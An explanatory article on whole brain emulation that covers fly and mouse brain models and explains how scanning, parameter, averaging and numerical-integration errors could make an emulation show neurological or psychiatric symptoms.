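# Neurological and psychiatric symptoms from errors in whole brain emulation

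## What is whole brain emulation, and what has been built so far?

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of a brain's parts, and the causal interactions between them, that is accurate enough to reproduce that brain's behaviour. The usual proposal is to scan a preserved brain in very fine detail, work out from the scan how its cells connect, and run the result as software. Researchers have built rough models of this kind for worms and flies. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and philosophers and neuroscientists dispute whether such an emulation would be conscious.

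Injury or disease in a living brain can cause people to have seizures, lose their language, hear voices, or fail to notice that one arm no longer moves. An emulation with errors in its scan, its model cells or its arithmetic might show similar symptoms. How seriously to take that possibility depends on how people build brain models and how good the current ones are.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in their survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either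 retrieve the memory or find none. Emulations also vary in fidelity, which is how closely they match the original brain in structure, activity and behaviour, so a model with the right kind of internal processes can still be a poor copy.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Inputs from other cells push the voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down its output fibre, the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike usually releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter that shifts the receiving cell's voltage. Excitation is input that makes a neuron more likely to fire, and inhibition is input that makes it less likely. Brains also use neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole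 populations of neurons respond.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. It can be written as a very large table of numbers. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes the entry in row *i* and column *j* as the count of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a plus or minus sign where the modeller knows whether the connection excites or inhibits. The table does not include the actual strength or delay of each synapse, or the electrical properties of the cells.

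### Scan, reconstruct, simulate

Scanning at this resolution destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope.

In the reconstruction step, software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. It makes split errors, which cut one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join two neurons as one. Human proofreaders look for both. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and branches more. The cost per neuron has nevertheless fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. PATHFINDER, a newer tracing program from Google, cuts the human share of the work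 by a factor of about 80.

A simulation represents each neuron with a small set of equations. The numbers in those equations, such as a cell's firing threshold or the strength of a synapse, are called parameters, and researchers must measure, infer or guess every one. The scan supplies only some of them, because electron microscope images show shapes well but reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a cell fires.

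Modellers also need recordings of neural activity in a living animal, ideally the same animal whose brain they later image under a microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method had yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The closest attempts covered about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons, mostly at sampling rates too slow to detect individual spikes.

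### A worked example: the fruit fly

The clearest demonstration of how far a connectome alone can go is a model of the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 127,400 proofread neurons and some 50 million synaptic connections, and made every neuron a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. A unit of this type sums its input, leaks charge over time and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. All the cells received identical electrical parameters, mostly from earlier fly studies. Two equations govern neuron *i*:

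$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac{g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}})}{T},\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt}=-\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here $v_i$ is the neuron's voltage and $g_i$ is the input that has recently reached it from other neurons. With no input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$ of −52 millivolts, at a pace that $T$ (20 milliseconds) sets. The input itself fades faster, with $\tau$ at 5 milliseconds. When some neuron *j* fires, $g_i$ jumps after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds by the amount

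$$w_{ji}=\pm\, n_{ji}\times 0.275\ \text{mV}$$

where $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i* in the connectome, and the sign is plus for an excitatory neuron and minus for an inhibitory one. At −45 millivolts neuron *i* fires, drops back to rest and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. With these constants, a single incoming spike can fire a resting neuron only if it arrives through roughly 160 synapses at once. Weaker connections have to deliver several spikes before the charge leaks away.

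The signs were based on software predictions of each neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses. The team tuned only the 0.275, setting it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

The team then switched on particular sensory neurons and tracked where the activity spread. Sugar input reached MN9 through a small part of the brain: 45 neurons responded to weak stimulation and 455 to strong. All ten cell types that earlier experiments had linked to sugar feeding responded.

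A harder test used living flies and optogenetics, a technique for making neurons fire with light. Of 106 cell types in the feeding region, the model predicted that 11 would raise the proboscis when activated, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 predicted to have no effect, 4 also raised it. The model also made an unexpected prediction about Ir94e taste neurons, which earlier work had tied to an attraction to low salt. In the simulation, these neurons suppressed feeding when the sugar was weak but could not abolish it when the sugar was strong. Experiments on real flies then showed both effects.

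Grooming served as an independent check on the model. Flies brush their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active, and stimulating 147 of those neurons in the model recovered the main members of the circuit that biologists had already worked out. Two groups of these touch neurons connect directly to the same relay cell, but only one drove it strongly in the model, and imaging in live flies showed the same result. Synapse counts alone would have suggested similar effects, since the stronger group connects through 103 synapses and the other through 78.

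Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 percent were correct. The figure falls to 84 percent without the optogenetic screen, where most cell types had no effect and predicting "no effect" was therefore an easy way to be right. The wiring data clearly contributed, because the sugar signal reached MN9 in every run with the true connectome but in only 1 run out of 100 with randomly shuffled connection strengths.

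The robustness checks are more relevant to emulation errors than the main accuracy score. Raising or lowering the global constant by 30 percent left accuracy at 88 and 85 percent respectively, although the team adjusted the sensory input to compensate. Changing the strength of inhibition relative to excitation by half lowered accuracy by only two or three points. Getting a synapse's sign wrong did more harm. The team had assumed that glutamate is inhibitory in the fly. When they treated it as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false positives in the optogenetic screen rose from 1 percent to 16 percent.

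These are forgiving conditions, though, with each run lasting one second. Neurons in the model are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting a resting cell does nothing, which is probably why the model was wrong about an inhibitory cell type called Phantom. It was also wrong about a type called Usnea, which seems to work through a neuropeptide, a slower chemical signal that the equations omit. Shiu and colleagues put little trust in the absolute firing rates. The fly is also a favourable animal for this approach. Mineault points out that its wiring is much the same from one individual to the next and largely determines what the circuits do, while learning shapes far more of the mammalian cortex. The success of a model based on synapse counts and one constant in a fly is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work in a person.

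### Flies with bodies, and a mouse cortex

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of this brain model steering a virtual fly towards food, stopping to groom, and eating. The original announcement, which Human Progress reposted, called it a whole-brain emulation and gave the underlying model's accuracy as 95 percent, while the paper reports 91 percent. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims.

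The system joins the brain model to NeuroMechFly, a published virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software converts events in the virtual world into sensory activity, updates the brain model, reads a handful of output neurons and moves the body accordingly. Separate controllers that learned to imitate walking flies produce the leg movements, while the brain model steers and adjusts speed. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body. The team chose a few of these and set by hand how strongly they affect speed or turning. The team calls the visual input "decorative" because it has little influence on what the virtual fly does. Hunger, learning and hormones are largely absent.

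In The Transmitter's article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu conceded that the result "is not a full blown copy of a fly". The article also describes how a worm's connectome, after similar training, made a virtual fly's body walk. This is a good reason to treat lifelike behaviour as weak evidence of fidelity.

One limitation of the Eon fly was that its map stopped at the neck. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a connectome that runs from the eyes through an intact neck to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*). It contains about 166,700 neurons. Producing it took 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*,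 count 125 million synaptic connections and call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons.

Hobbyists began using the new connectome at once. Two days after publication, a graduate student at Georgia Tech had a fly running on it inside the game Minecraft, with help only from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026). Versions that play Doom and Super Mario 64 followed, as Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* records. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and concluded, "We have not uploaded flies." Most of them, Mineault found, do not carry a signal all the way from sensation to movement through the connectome. In some, a flexible trained program added on top produces the behaviour. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on a single track and could not handle others.

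More careful work on the body is under way. At a neuroscience conference in November 2026, researchers from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia presented a model that links each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to their sensory neurons (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*). When the team prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a set of neurons descending from the brain became active in a pattern like the one in living flies.

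Work on mammals has advanced mostly in computing scale. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team ran a model of the entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model links 86 brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Each neuron is a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, whereas the fly model represents each neuron as a single point. One second of brain time took at most 32 seconds to compute. But no synapse-level map of a mouse's cortex exists, so the team assembled its model from databases of cell types and of connections between regions. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity (the brain's ability to rewire itself), neuromodulators and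 detailed sensory input. He warned that running a brain model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is ...".

### The distance to a human brain

Arkhipov's warning fits the general finding of Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Arkhipov. Computers limit emulation at mammalian scale, mainly because of memory and the speed at which chips can exchange data, but the lack of measurements is a bigger problem. Very few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same individual, and even those mostly lack the molecular information needed to set the parameters. Nobody can yet reliably infer what a neuron does from its structure. Researchers have no agreed test of whether an emulation is good, and they don't yet know whether it needs biological details such as glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical junctions between neurons or particular proteins.

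A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 100 and 1,000 trillion synapses. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 cells, and proofreaders had finished 104 of them when the data was first released. At the scanning speeds Zanichelli and colleagues considered, imaging an entire human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel and produce 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes of images. They think recording every neuron in a living human brain will probably never be possible, so researchers would have to infer most of a human emulation's parameters from the brain's structure.

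In 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. It covered about five minutes of brain time, at about 1/120 of real speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and the simulated neurons had only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses they should have had. By the definitions above, it is a human-scale simulation but nowhere near an emulation of that researcher.

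Forecasts of when emulations will arrive vary. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of the human brain probably in a few decades. Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, without any one person's memories or personality, because modellers would have to pool data from many brains to fill gaps.

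## Why might a copied brain be ill when the original was healthy?

An emulation of a healthy person could fall ill because it inherited the human brain's vulnerability to illness, or because its builders made a mistake. Krzanowski and Krzanowski, a philosopher and a psychiatrist, raise both possibilities in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* (2023) and concentrate on inherited vulnerability. They note that every artefact has flaws and that some flaws in an emulation might count as mental disorders, but they do not develop the point.

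### Inherited vulnerability

Their argument has three premises:

1. The brain does everything that the mind does.
2. Human brains are prone to mental disorder.
3. An emulation, by definition, does whatever the original brain does.

If all three hold, an emulation is as prone to mental disorder as the brain it copies. Krzanowski and Krzanowski restrict the claim to emulations complete enough to reproduce a particular person's mind. They also assume that the original had no diagnosis, since a faithful copy of a disordered brain would be disordered too.

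The premise that the human brain has a propensity for mental illness looks safe. According to figures cited in the paper, 21 percent of American adults had a mental illness in 2020, and 5.6 percent had a serious one. But the paper uses "capacity" and "propensity" interchangeably. A brain has the capacity for depression if some circumstances would make it depressed, while its propensity, or how likely it is to become depressed, depends on which circumstances it meets. An exact copy would share the original's capacity, but it would live in a very different world, perhaps without a body or any company, so its risk could be much higher or lower.

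The premise that all mental functions belong to the brain is more doubtful. Krzanowski and Krzanowski acknowledge the objection that people think with their whole bodies, but don't answer it. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, takes roughly that position in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*: "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts." Some mental illness does start outside the brain. An underactive thyroid can cause depression, and an infection can cause delirium. An emulation with no thyroid could not become depressed this way unless its builders set the simulated level of thyroid hormone wrong.

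The argument relies mostly on the premise that an emulation reproduces the brain's functions, which is true only because the paper defines emulation that way. The conclusion therefore applies to perfect copies. Real copies will leave things out, and nobody knows how much they can safely omit. An imperfect emulation might even lack the mechanism behind some human disorder and so be immune to it. The argument does show that accuracy alone would not guarantee mental health. It doesn't show how often an inaccurate copy would be ill, because that depends on the construction flaws that the paper sets aside.

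### What would count as a disorder?

Krzanowski and Krzanowski adopt the definition of mental disorder in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. It requires a clinically significant disturbance in a person's thinking, emotional control or behaviour that reflects a dysfunction in the underlying processes. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 has nearly the same wording and adds that these disturbances usually go with distress or with impairment in important areas of life. For an emulation, Krzanowski and Krzanowski interpret "personal functioning" as the functioning of the artefact. This substitution is awkward because an artefact can do its job while the mind in it is miserable, or fail at its job without any distress.

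An emulation could differ from its original, from what is normal for humans, or from a state that is good for the emulation itself. An exact copy of a chronically depressed person is still ill and unhappy. A copy that wakes up with a new taste in music differs from the original but has nothing wrong with it. A copy that never needs sleep is far outside human norms and may be better off for it. Engineers checking fidelity would catch only differences from the original, while a doctor would look mainly for distress and impairment.

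Despite its title, *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) is about emulations diverging from the original rather than malfunctioning. Neurons are noisy, and Shores thinks their noise may be "wild", meaning that extreme fluctuations occur far more often than a bell curve predicts and each has unpredictable after-effects. A copy of a slot machine that paid out on exactly the same pulls as the original would lack the unpredictability that makes it a slot machine, while a copy with its own randomness would soon produce different results. An emulated person with realistic noise would diverge from the original in the same way, and Shores suggests that the result might be a different person altogether.

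Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose 2008 roadmap both papers discuss, accept that noise rules out an exact match but expect the emulation's brain states to remain meaningful. That seems right as far as illness goes. If the original person could start the same day over, the same noise would make it go differently, and nobody would call that a symptom. Shores also doubts that a digital computer can supply the right kind of noise, but this point is weaker because ordinary software can generate noise with the same statistics.

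### When errors cancel and when they don't

Every parameter in an emulation will be slightly wrong. Whether this matters depends more on the errors' independence than on their size.

Take a model neuron with 10,000 equal inputs, and suppose the modellers' estimate of each input's strength is off by about 20 percent, too high in some cases and too low in others. Independent errors mostly cancel in the sum, where the typical error is

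$$\frac{20\%}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.2\%.$$

If every estimate is instead 5 percent too high, the sum is also 5 percent too high, no matter how many inputs are added. A small shared bias can therefore do more damage than a much larger random error. Shared biases are easy to introduce because modellers tend to apply one rule to millions of synapses, as in the fruit fly model with its strength constant and its assumption about glutamate. Tracing and rounding errors can also be random or systematic.

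The random errors also cancel best when there are many inputs of similar size. If 100 strong synapses carry nearly all of the signal, the random error in the sum rises to 2 percent.

Subtraction makes things worse. Neurons respond to the difference between excitation and inhibition, and in many circuits the two are large and nearly equal. If excitation is 100 units and inhibition is 95, the net input is 5. Overestimating excitation by 5 percent raises it to 105 and the net input to 10, so a 5 percent error has doubled the signal. In general, a fractional error $b$ in excitation alone produces a fractional error in the net input of

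$$\frac{bE}{E-I}$$

where $E$ is excitation and $I$ is inhibition. With these numbers the error grows twentyfold. Even the harmless-looking random errors grow. If excitation and inhibition each come from 10,000 inputs with independent 20 percent errors, the typical error in the net input is about 5.5 percent. On the other hand, if excitation and inhibition are both 5 percent too high, the net input is 5.25, which is only 5 percent off. The dangerous bias is one that affects excitation and inhibition differently.

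This may partly explain why changes affected the fly model so little. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, so there was no fine balance to upset by changing the strength of inhibition. Mammalian cortex, by contrast, is constantly active. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* (Antolík, Cagnol and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated patch of cortex in which excitation and inhibition balance as they do in recordings from cats. In one layer of the model, inhibitory cells receive almost as much excitation as their excitatory neighbours but about a third less inhibition, so they fire faster and respond to a wider range of edge orientations. Real cat neurons show a similar difference, so this is not a fault in the model, but it shows that a change in balance alters what a cell responds to as well as how much it fires. Larger imbalances can lead to runaway firing.

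### Different parameters, same behaviour

Many different combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths can produce the same activity in a living circuit, which biologists call degeneracy, so a difference from the original brain's parameters is not always an error.

The standard demonstration comes from the lobster's stomach, where a small group of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating sequence of three bursts that drives digestive muscles. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from no effect to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed, and used five or six versions of each neuron. They ran all 20,250,000 combinations, and about 20 percent produced bursts in the right order. They also compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period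 and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters, and 452,516 combinations (2.2 percent) passed this stricter test. Some of these circuits produced almost indistinguishable output even though their synapse strengths differed at least threefold.

The synapse from the LP neuron to the PY group was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in real lobsters. An error that made this synapse too strong would usually break the rhythm. The other six synapses could take any of the tested values if the rest of the circuit had compatible values.

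Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can settle how much real circuits vary. Measurements do show considerable variation, though. When Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron from 22 crabs, each varied by a factor of three or four. (A conductance is a measure of how easily current flows through a type of channel or synapse.)

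A wrong parameter in an emulation may do no harm if the whole set still works. But checking each parameter against a normal range is not enough, because a combination of normal values can still fail. Prinz and colleagues varied the strengths across the entire functional range, rather than by the small amounts expected from measurement error, so their 2.2 percent figure does not estimate how often a slightly inaccurate emulation would work.

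Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 models of the pyloric circuit with similar rhythms but different parameters. They then changed the parameters at random by up to a chosen percentage, 1,000 times for each percentage. The share of runs with a normal rhythm fell gradually as the errors grew. In all 100 models, errors in the neurons' own (intrinsic) conductances did more harm than errors in the synapses, perhaps partly because each model has 27 intrinsic conductances and only seven synapses. If the result carries over to brains, it is a problem for emulation, because intrinsic conductances depend on ion channels, which scans barely reveal. Fournier and colleagues expect similar results in other rhythmic circuits but say that nobody has made the comparison for cortex. All the synapses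 in their circuit are inhibitory, and they think excitatory circuits might be more sensitive to synaptic changes.

### Why an average brain may not work

Modellers often fill gaps in their data by averaging measurements from many cells or animals, and the generic human emulations that Schons expects would depend on this averaging. It reduces random measurement error but can produce a modelled cell unlike any of those measured.

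Golowasch and colleagues generated 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances. Of these, 164 fired regular bursts of one spike each. A neuron built from the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst. The team then drew 500 more sets of values from within one standard deviation of the average, and only 28 percent of the resulting neurons behaved like the original 164.

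A cell fires a second spike in a burst only if it has enough sodium current to start the spike and enough potassium current to reset the voltage after the first. Cells that fire one spike per burst therefore have low sodium conductance, low potassium conductance or both, and they form an L shape when the two conductances are plotted against each other. One of these cells has a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20, and another has 50 and 100. Their average is 225 and 60, which falls in the gap between the arms of the L. A model neuron close to that average, though with different values for its other conductances, fired more than one spike per burst.

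Averaging worked for the cells that fired several spikes per burst, but it fails when the average falls outside the region of parameter values that the working cells occupy. The usual statistics do not reveal this. An emulation made from averages could have accurate data for every parameter and still contain neurons that behave unlike any person's. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring several properties together in the same cell, which would be an enormous task for a whole brain.

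### Do errors grow, or does feedback suppress them?

Some people who think about emulation intuitively expect small errors at billions of synapses to compound until the emulation's thoughts become incoherent within minutes. Others expect feedback to keep small errors small, because brains already cope with noise and damage. Both views make borderline cases seem unlikely, since an emulation would either work or plainly fail.

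A simple equation shows why that is too neat. Let $e_t$ be the error in some quantity at step $t$, such as a group of neurons' firing rate. Let $a$ be the fraction of the error that carries over to the next step, and $d$ the new error that a wrong parameter adds each time:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + d.$$

If $a$ is below 1, the error settles at $d/(1-a)$. With $d$ at 1 percent, it settles at 2 percent when $a$ is 0.5 and at 20 percent when $a$ is 0.95. If $a$ is 1 or more, the error keeps growing until something else stops it, such as the neurons' maximum firing rate. A wrong parameter adds error at every step, whereas a one-off disturbance like a single mistimed spike adds error only once, and that error dies away if $a$ is below 1. Feedback limits the damage from a wrong parameter but doesn't remove it. How much damage remains depends on the circuit, and borderline cases should be common.

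Living brains also have slower feedback that changes the parameters themselves. In homeostatic compensation, a neuron that has been too active or too quiet for a long time adjusts its ion channels and synapses to bring its average activity back towards a target. For example, if experimenters cut the crustacean stomach circuit off from the rest of the nervous system, its rhythm stops and then returns over several days.

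An emulation that included this process might repair some of its own errors, but the process regulates only average activity, so the pyloric neurons could have the right average activity and still fire in the wrong order. Stolting and Beer (2026), in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, tested how often local regulation is enough in 100 simplified models of the circuit. They used an evolutionary search to find the best regulation rules for each model, then disturbed two of the three neurons and let the rules act. In 71 circuits, the best rules restored the rhythm after every disturbance tested. In 26, they restored it after only some disturbances, and in the other 3, the search never found a rule that worked.

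The regulation rules succeeded when only working versions of the circuit could reach the target activity levels. When broken versions could reach them too, regulation sometimes settled on a broken one. Some rules pushed a healthy circuit out of its working range. So if an emulation's neurons had the wrong targets, regulation could itself cause illness. These models have only three neurons and two regulated parameters, so their success and failure rates can't be used to estimate rates in a human brain.

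Compensation takes hours or days in animals, so a test run of a few minutes would end before it helped. A fault can also appear late. *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage* describes a self-regulating model neuron that seemed to reach its target activity within five minutes, but its conductances kept changing. By 20 to 30 minutes the shape of its activity had changed, and by 50 minutes it had switched to steady firing.

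### How fitting can hide a fault

When a model's output doesn't match the recordings, modellers adjust its free parameters until it does. The adjusted values can then compensate for something the model lacks.

Suppose a real neuron gets 80 units of drive from its synapses and 20 from a neuromodulator, and a model omits the neuromodulator. Fitting the model to the neuron's recorded activity will make the model's synapses 25 percent too strong, so that they supply all 100 units, and the model will pass the test. If the synaptic input then halves, the real neuron gets 60 units and the model gets 50. If the neuromodulator doubles instead, the real neuron gets 120 and the model still gets 100. The error was already there, but the fitted parameter hid it under the conditions tested. Golowasch and colleagues raise a related possibility, that some of modellers' fine-tuning corrects for failures of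 averaging rather than errors of measurement.

Antolík and colleagues warn that detailed models with many free parameters risk over-fitting, which means matching the data at hand without capturing what produced it. They suggest testing one fixed set of parameters against as many different experiments as possible. Perturbing the model is another useful check. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* reports that pyloric circuits with the same normal rhythm break down in different ways at extreme temperatures. Similarly, an emulation fitted only to recordings made at rest might seem well in a calm conversation but fail under stress, fatigue or strong emotion.

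### An error that looks like a preference

Some errors would produce no symptom at all. The best evidence for this comes from fruit flies choosing between smells.

Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025), in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, gave genetically identical flies, raised in the same conditions, a choice between two unpleasant odours and found that individual flies had stable preferences. They then recorded activity in the region where smell receptor neurons pass their signals to projection neurons, which carry them deeper into the brain. Receptor activity did not predict which odour a fly would choose, but projection neuron activity accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in preference among 69 flies. This link depended mainly on the balance of activity between DM2 and DC2, two of the roughly 50 clusters of synapses in the region. The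 density of a protein found at the receptor neurons' synapses also weakly predicted preference, accounting for about 9 percent of the variation.

To test whether differences in synapses could produce this pattern, the team used the connectome of one fly to build a leaky integrate-and-fire model of the region with 3,062 neurons. They hand-tuned its four free parameters, one for the sensitivity of each cell type, until the model reproduced four known features of the real circuit. They then made thousands of variants. Changing the density of all the synapses entering a cluster produced the pattern found in living flies, as did resampling the receptor neurons that feed the cluster, but random variation in the timing of incoming spikes did not. This is what one would expect, since timing noise tends to average out while a change shared by a whole cluster does not.

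Churgin and colleagues took the formula linking activity to choice in real flies and applied it to variants of the same healthy circuit. The predicted preferences differed between variants. An emulator who misjudged the density of synapses in DM2 could therefore produce a normal fly that prefers the other smell.

Most of the variation in preference remains unexplained, although the team estimates that noisy measurements hide part of the link. The simulated flies have no bodies and make no choices, and their responses varied less than those of real flies, partly because the model leaves out some of the biology. Nobody has shown that human tastes depend on synapse density in a similar way.

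If something similar holds for people, an emulation might be a little more cautious than the original, or less fond of an old friend. A psychiatrist would find nothing wrong, because either trait is normal. Only someone who knew the original well, or had good records of that person's behavior before the scan, could tell that the copy was inaccurate.

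## Can the arithmetic of the simulation cause symptoms?

An emulation with a perfect scan and perfect parameters would still contain errors, because a computer can only approximate the equations it runs. Most are tiny and harmless, but a few can change how a network behaves. One error found in a model of the fly brain could make neurons fire when inhibition should have silenced them.

### Time steps and rounded spikes

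A neuron's voltage changes continuously, but a simulator calculates it only at intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. The simplest procedure, the Euler method, calculates each quantity's rate of change at the start of a step and keeps that rate constant until the end. In the fruit fly model, the input to a neuron fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so 36.8 percent of it should remain after 5 milliseconds. Euler steps of 0.1 milliseconds leave 36.4 percent, but steps of 1 millisecond leave only 32.8 percent.

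Exact integration avoids this error by using the known solution of the equation. Here it multiplies the input by $e^{-h/5}$ at every step of $h$ milliseconds, which gives the right value for any step size. The method requires linear equations. The equations for leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with simple synapses are linear between spikes, but those for models whose ion channels open and close with the voltage are not.

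Simulators can also get spike times wrong, because many check the voltage only at the end of each step and record any spike there. Suppose the threshold is −45 millivolts and the voltage rises from −46 to −44 during one step of 0.1 milliseconds. The neuron crossed the threshold about halfway through, so the simulator records the spike about 0.05 milliseconds late. This rounding always makes spikes late, so the timing errors do not cancel. If the voltage crosses the threshold and falls back within the step, the simulator misses the spike altogether.

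Interpolation corrects spike timing by fitting a line or curve between the known voltages and estimating when it crosses the threshold. *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations* (Morrison, Straube and colleagues, 2007) combined interpolation with exact integration. Halving the time step only halved the timing error without interpolation, but reduced it about sixteenfold with a cubic curve. The simulator also had to use the precise arrival times of incoming spikes, because rounding them lost most of this gain.

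### False synchrony

Rounding can also make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. If one neuron fires 0.01 milliseconds into a step and another fires at 0.09, the simulator treats the two spikes as simultaneous. Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998), in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, found that the Euler method and the more accurate second-order Runge-Kutta method needed very small steps to reproduce the synchrony of large networks. They proposed a modified method that interpolates to estimate when each spike occurs within a step. Shelley and Tao (2001), in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks*, report that Shelley had developed this method independently.

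Morrison and colleagues extended the test to a network of 128 neurons that all excited one another. They scored synchrony from 0, when the neurons' voltages vary independently, to 1, when they vary identically. With rounded spike times, the score was considerably wrong even at steps of about 0.03 milliseconds, finer than the usual 0.1. With interpolated spike times, it was accurate at 0.25 milliseconds. The error disappeared as the network approached independent firing.

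That last result is somewhat reassuring, because neurons in a healthy cortex mostly fire irregularly and out of sync. A coarse time step would probably do more harm in circuits that already tend to synchronise, such as those that generate rhythms or are close to a seizure. But the test network had no inhibition and no noise, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a brain.

False synchrony could also alter synapses, and the changes would remain after the time step was corrected. In many models, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the order and spacing of spikes. *Reproducing Polychronization*, which examines a well-known model with steps of 1 millisecond, warns that artificial synchrony would affect this kind of learning. A team cannot safely choose the time step by testing a small patch of brain, because Crone, Boothe and colleagues (2018) found in *Time step sensitivity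 in large scale compartmental models of the neocortex* that steps chosen for small networks transferred poorly to larger ones.

### When inhibition makes a neuron fire

The error that comes closest to a symptom is one that Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019) had to remove from their simulation of 20,089 fly neurons, described in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*. In their model, as in a real cell, the current from an inhibitory synapse is proportional to the difference between the receiving neuron's voltage and the reversal potential, here −70 millivolts. Inhibition therefore lowers the voltage when it is above −70 and raises it when it is below. In a real neuron, inhibition alone can bring the voltage towards −70 but never past it, because the current weakens as the voltage gets closer.

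A simulator that works out the pull at the start of a step and keeps it constant can overshoot. If we ignore all other currents, one step changes the voltage $V$ to

$$V_{\text{new}} = V - k\,(V + 70),$$

where $k$ grows with the strength of the inhibition and the length of the step. When $k$ is 0.3, a neuron at −50 moves to −56 and then continues smoothly towards −70. But some neurons in the fly model received input from an extremely large number of inhibitory cells. With $k$ at 3, an illustrative value, the voltage goes as follows:

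| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct voltage (mV) | −50 | −69 | −70 |
| Simulated voltage (mV) | −50 | −110 | +10 |
| Simulated voltage with a cap (mV) | −50 | −75 | −60 |

In the first step, inhibition lowers the simulated voltage to 40 millivolts below the reversal potential. In the second, it raises the voltage by 120 millivolts, far past the threshold of −45 millivolts, and the neuron fires.

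Huang and colleagues prevented this by capping the voltage change in one step at 25 millivolts, the difference between the threshold (−45 millivolts) and the reversal potential (−70 millivolts). Since inhibition raises the voltage only when it is below −70 millivolts, a rise of 25 millivolts can't reach the threshold.

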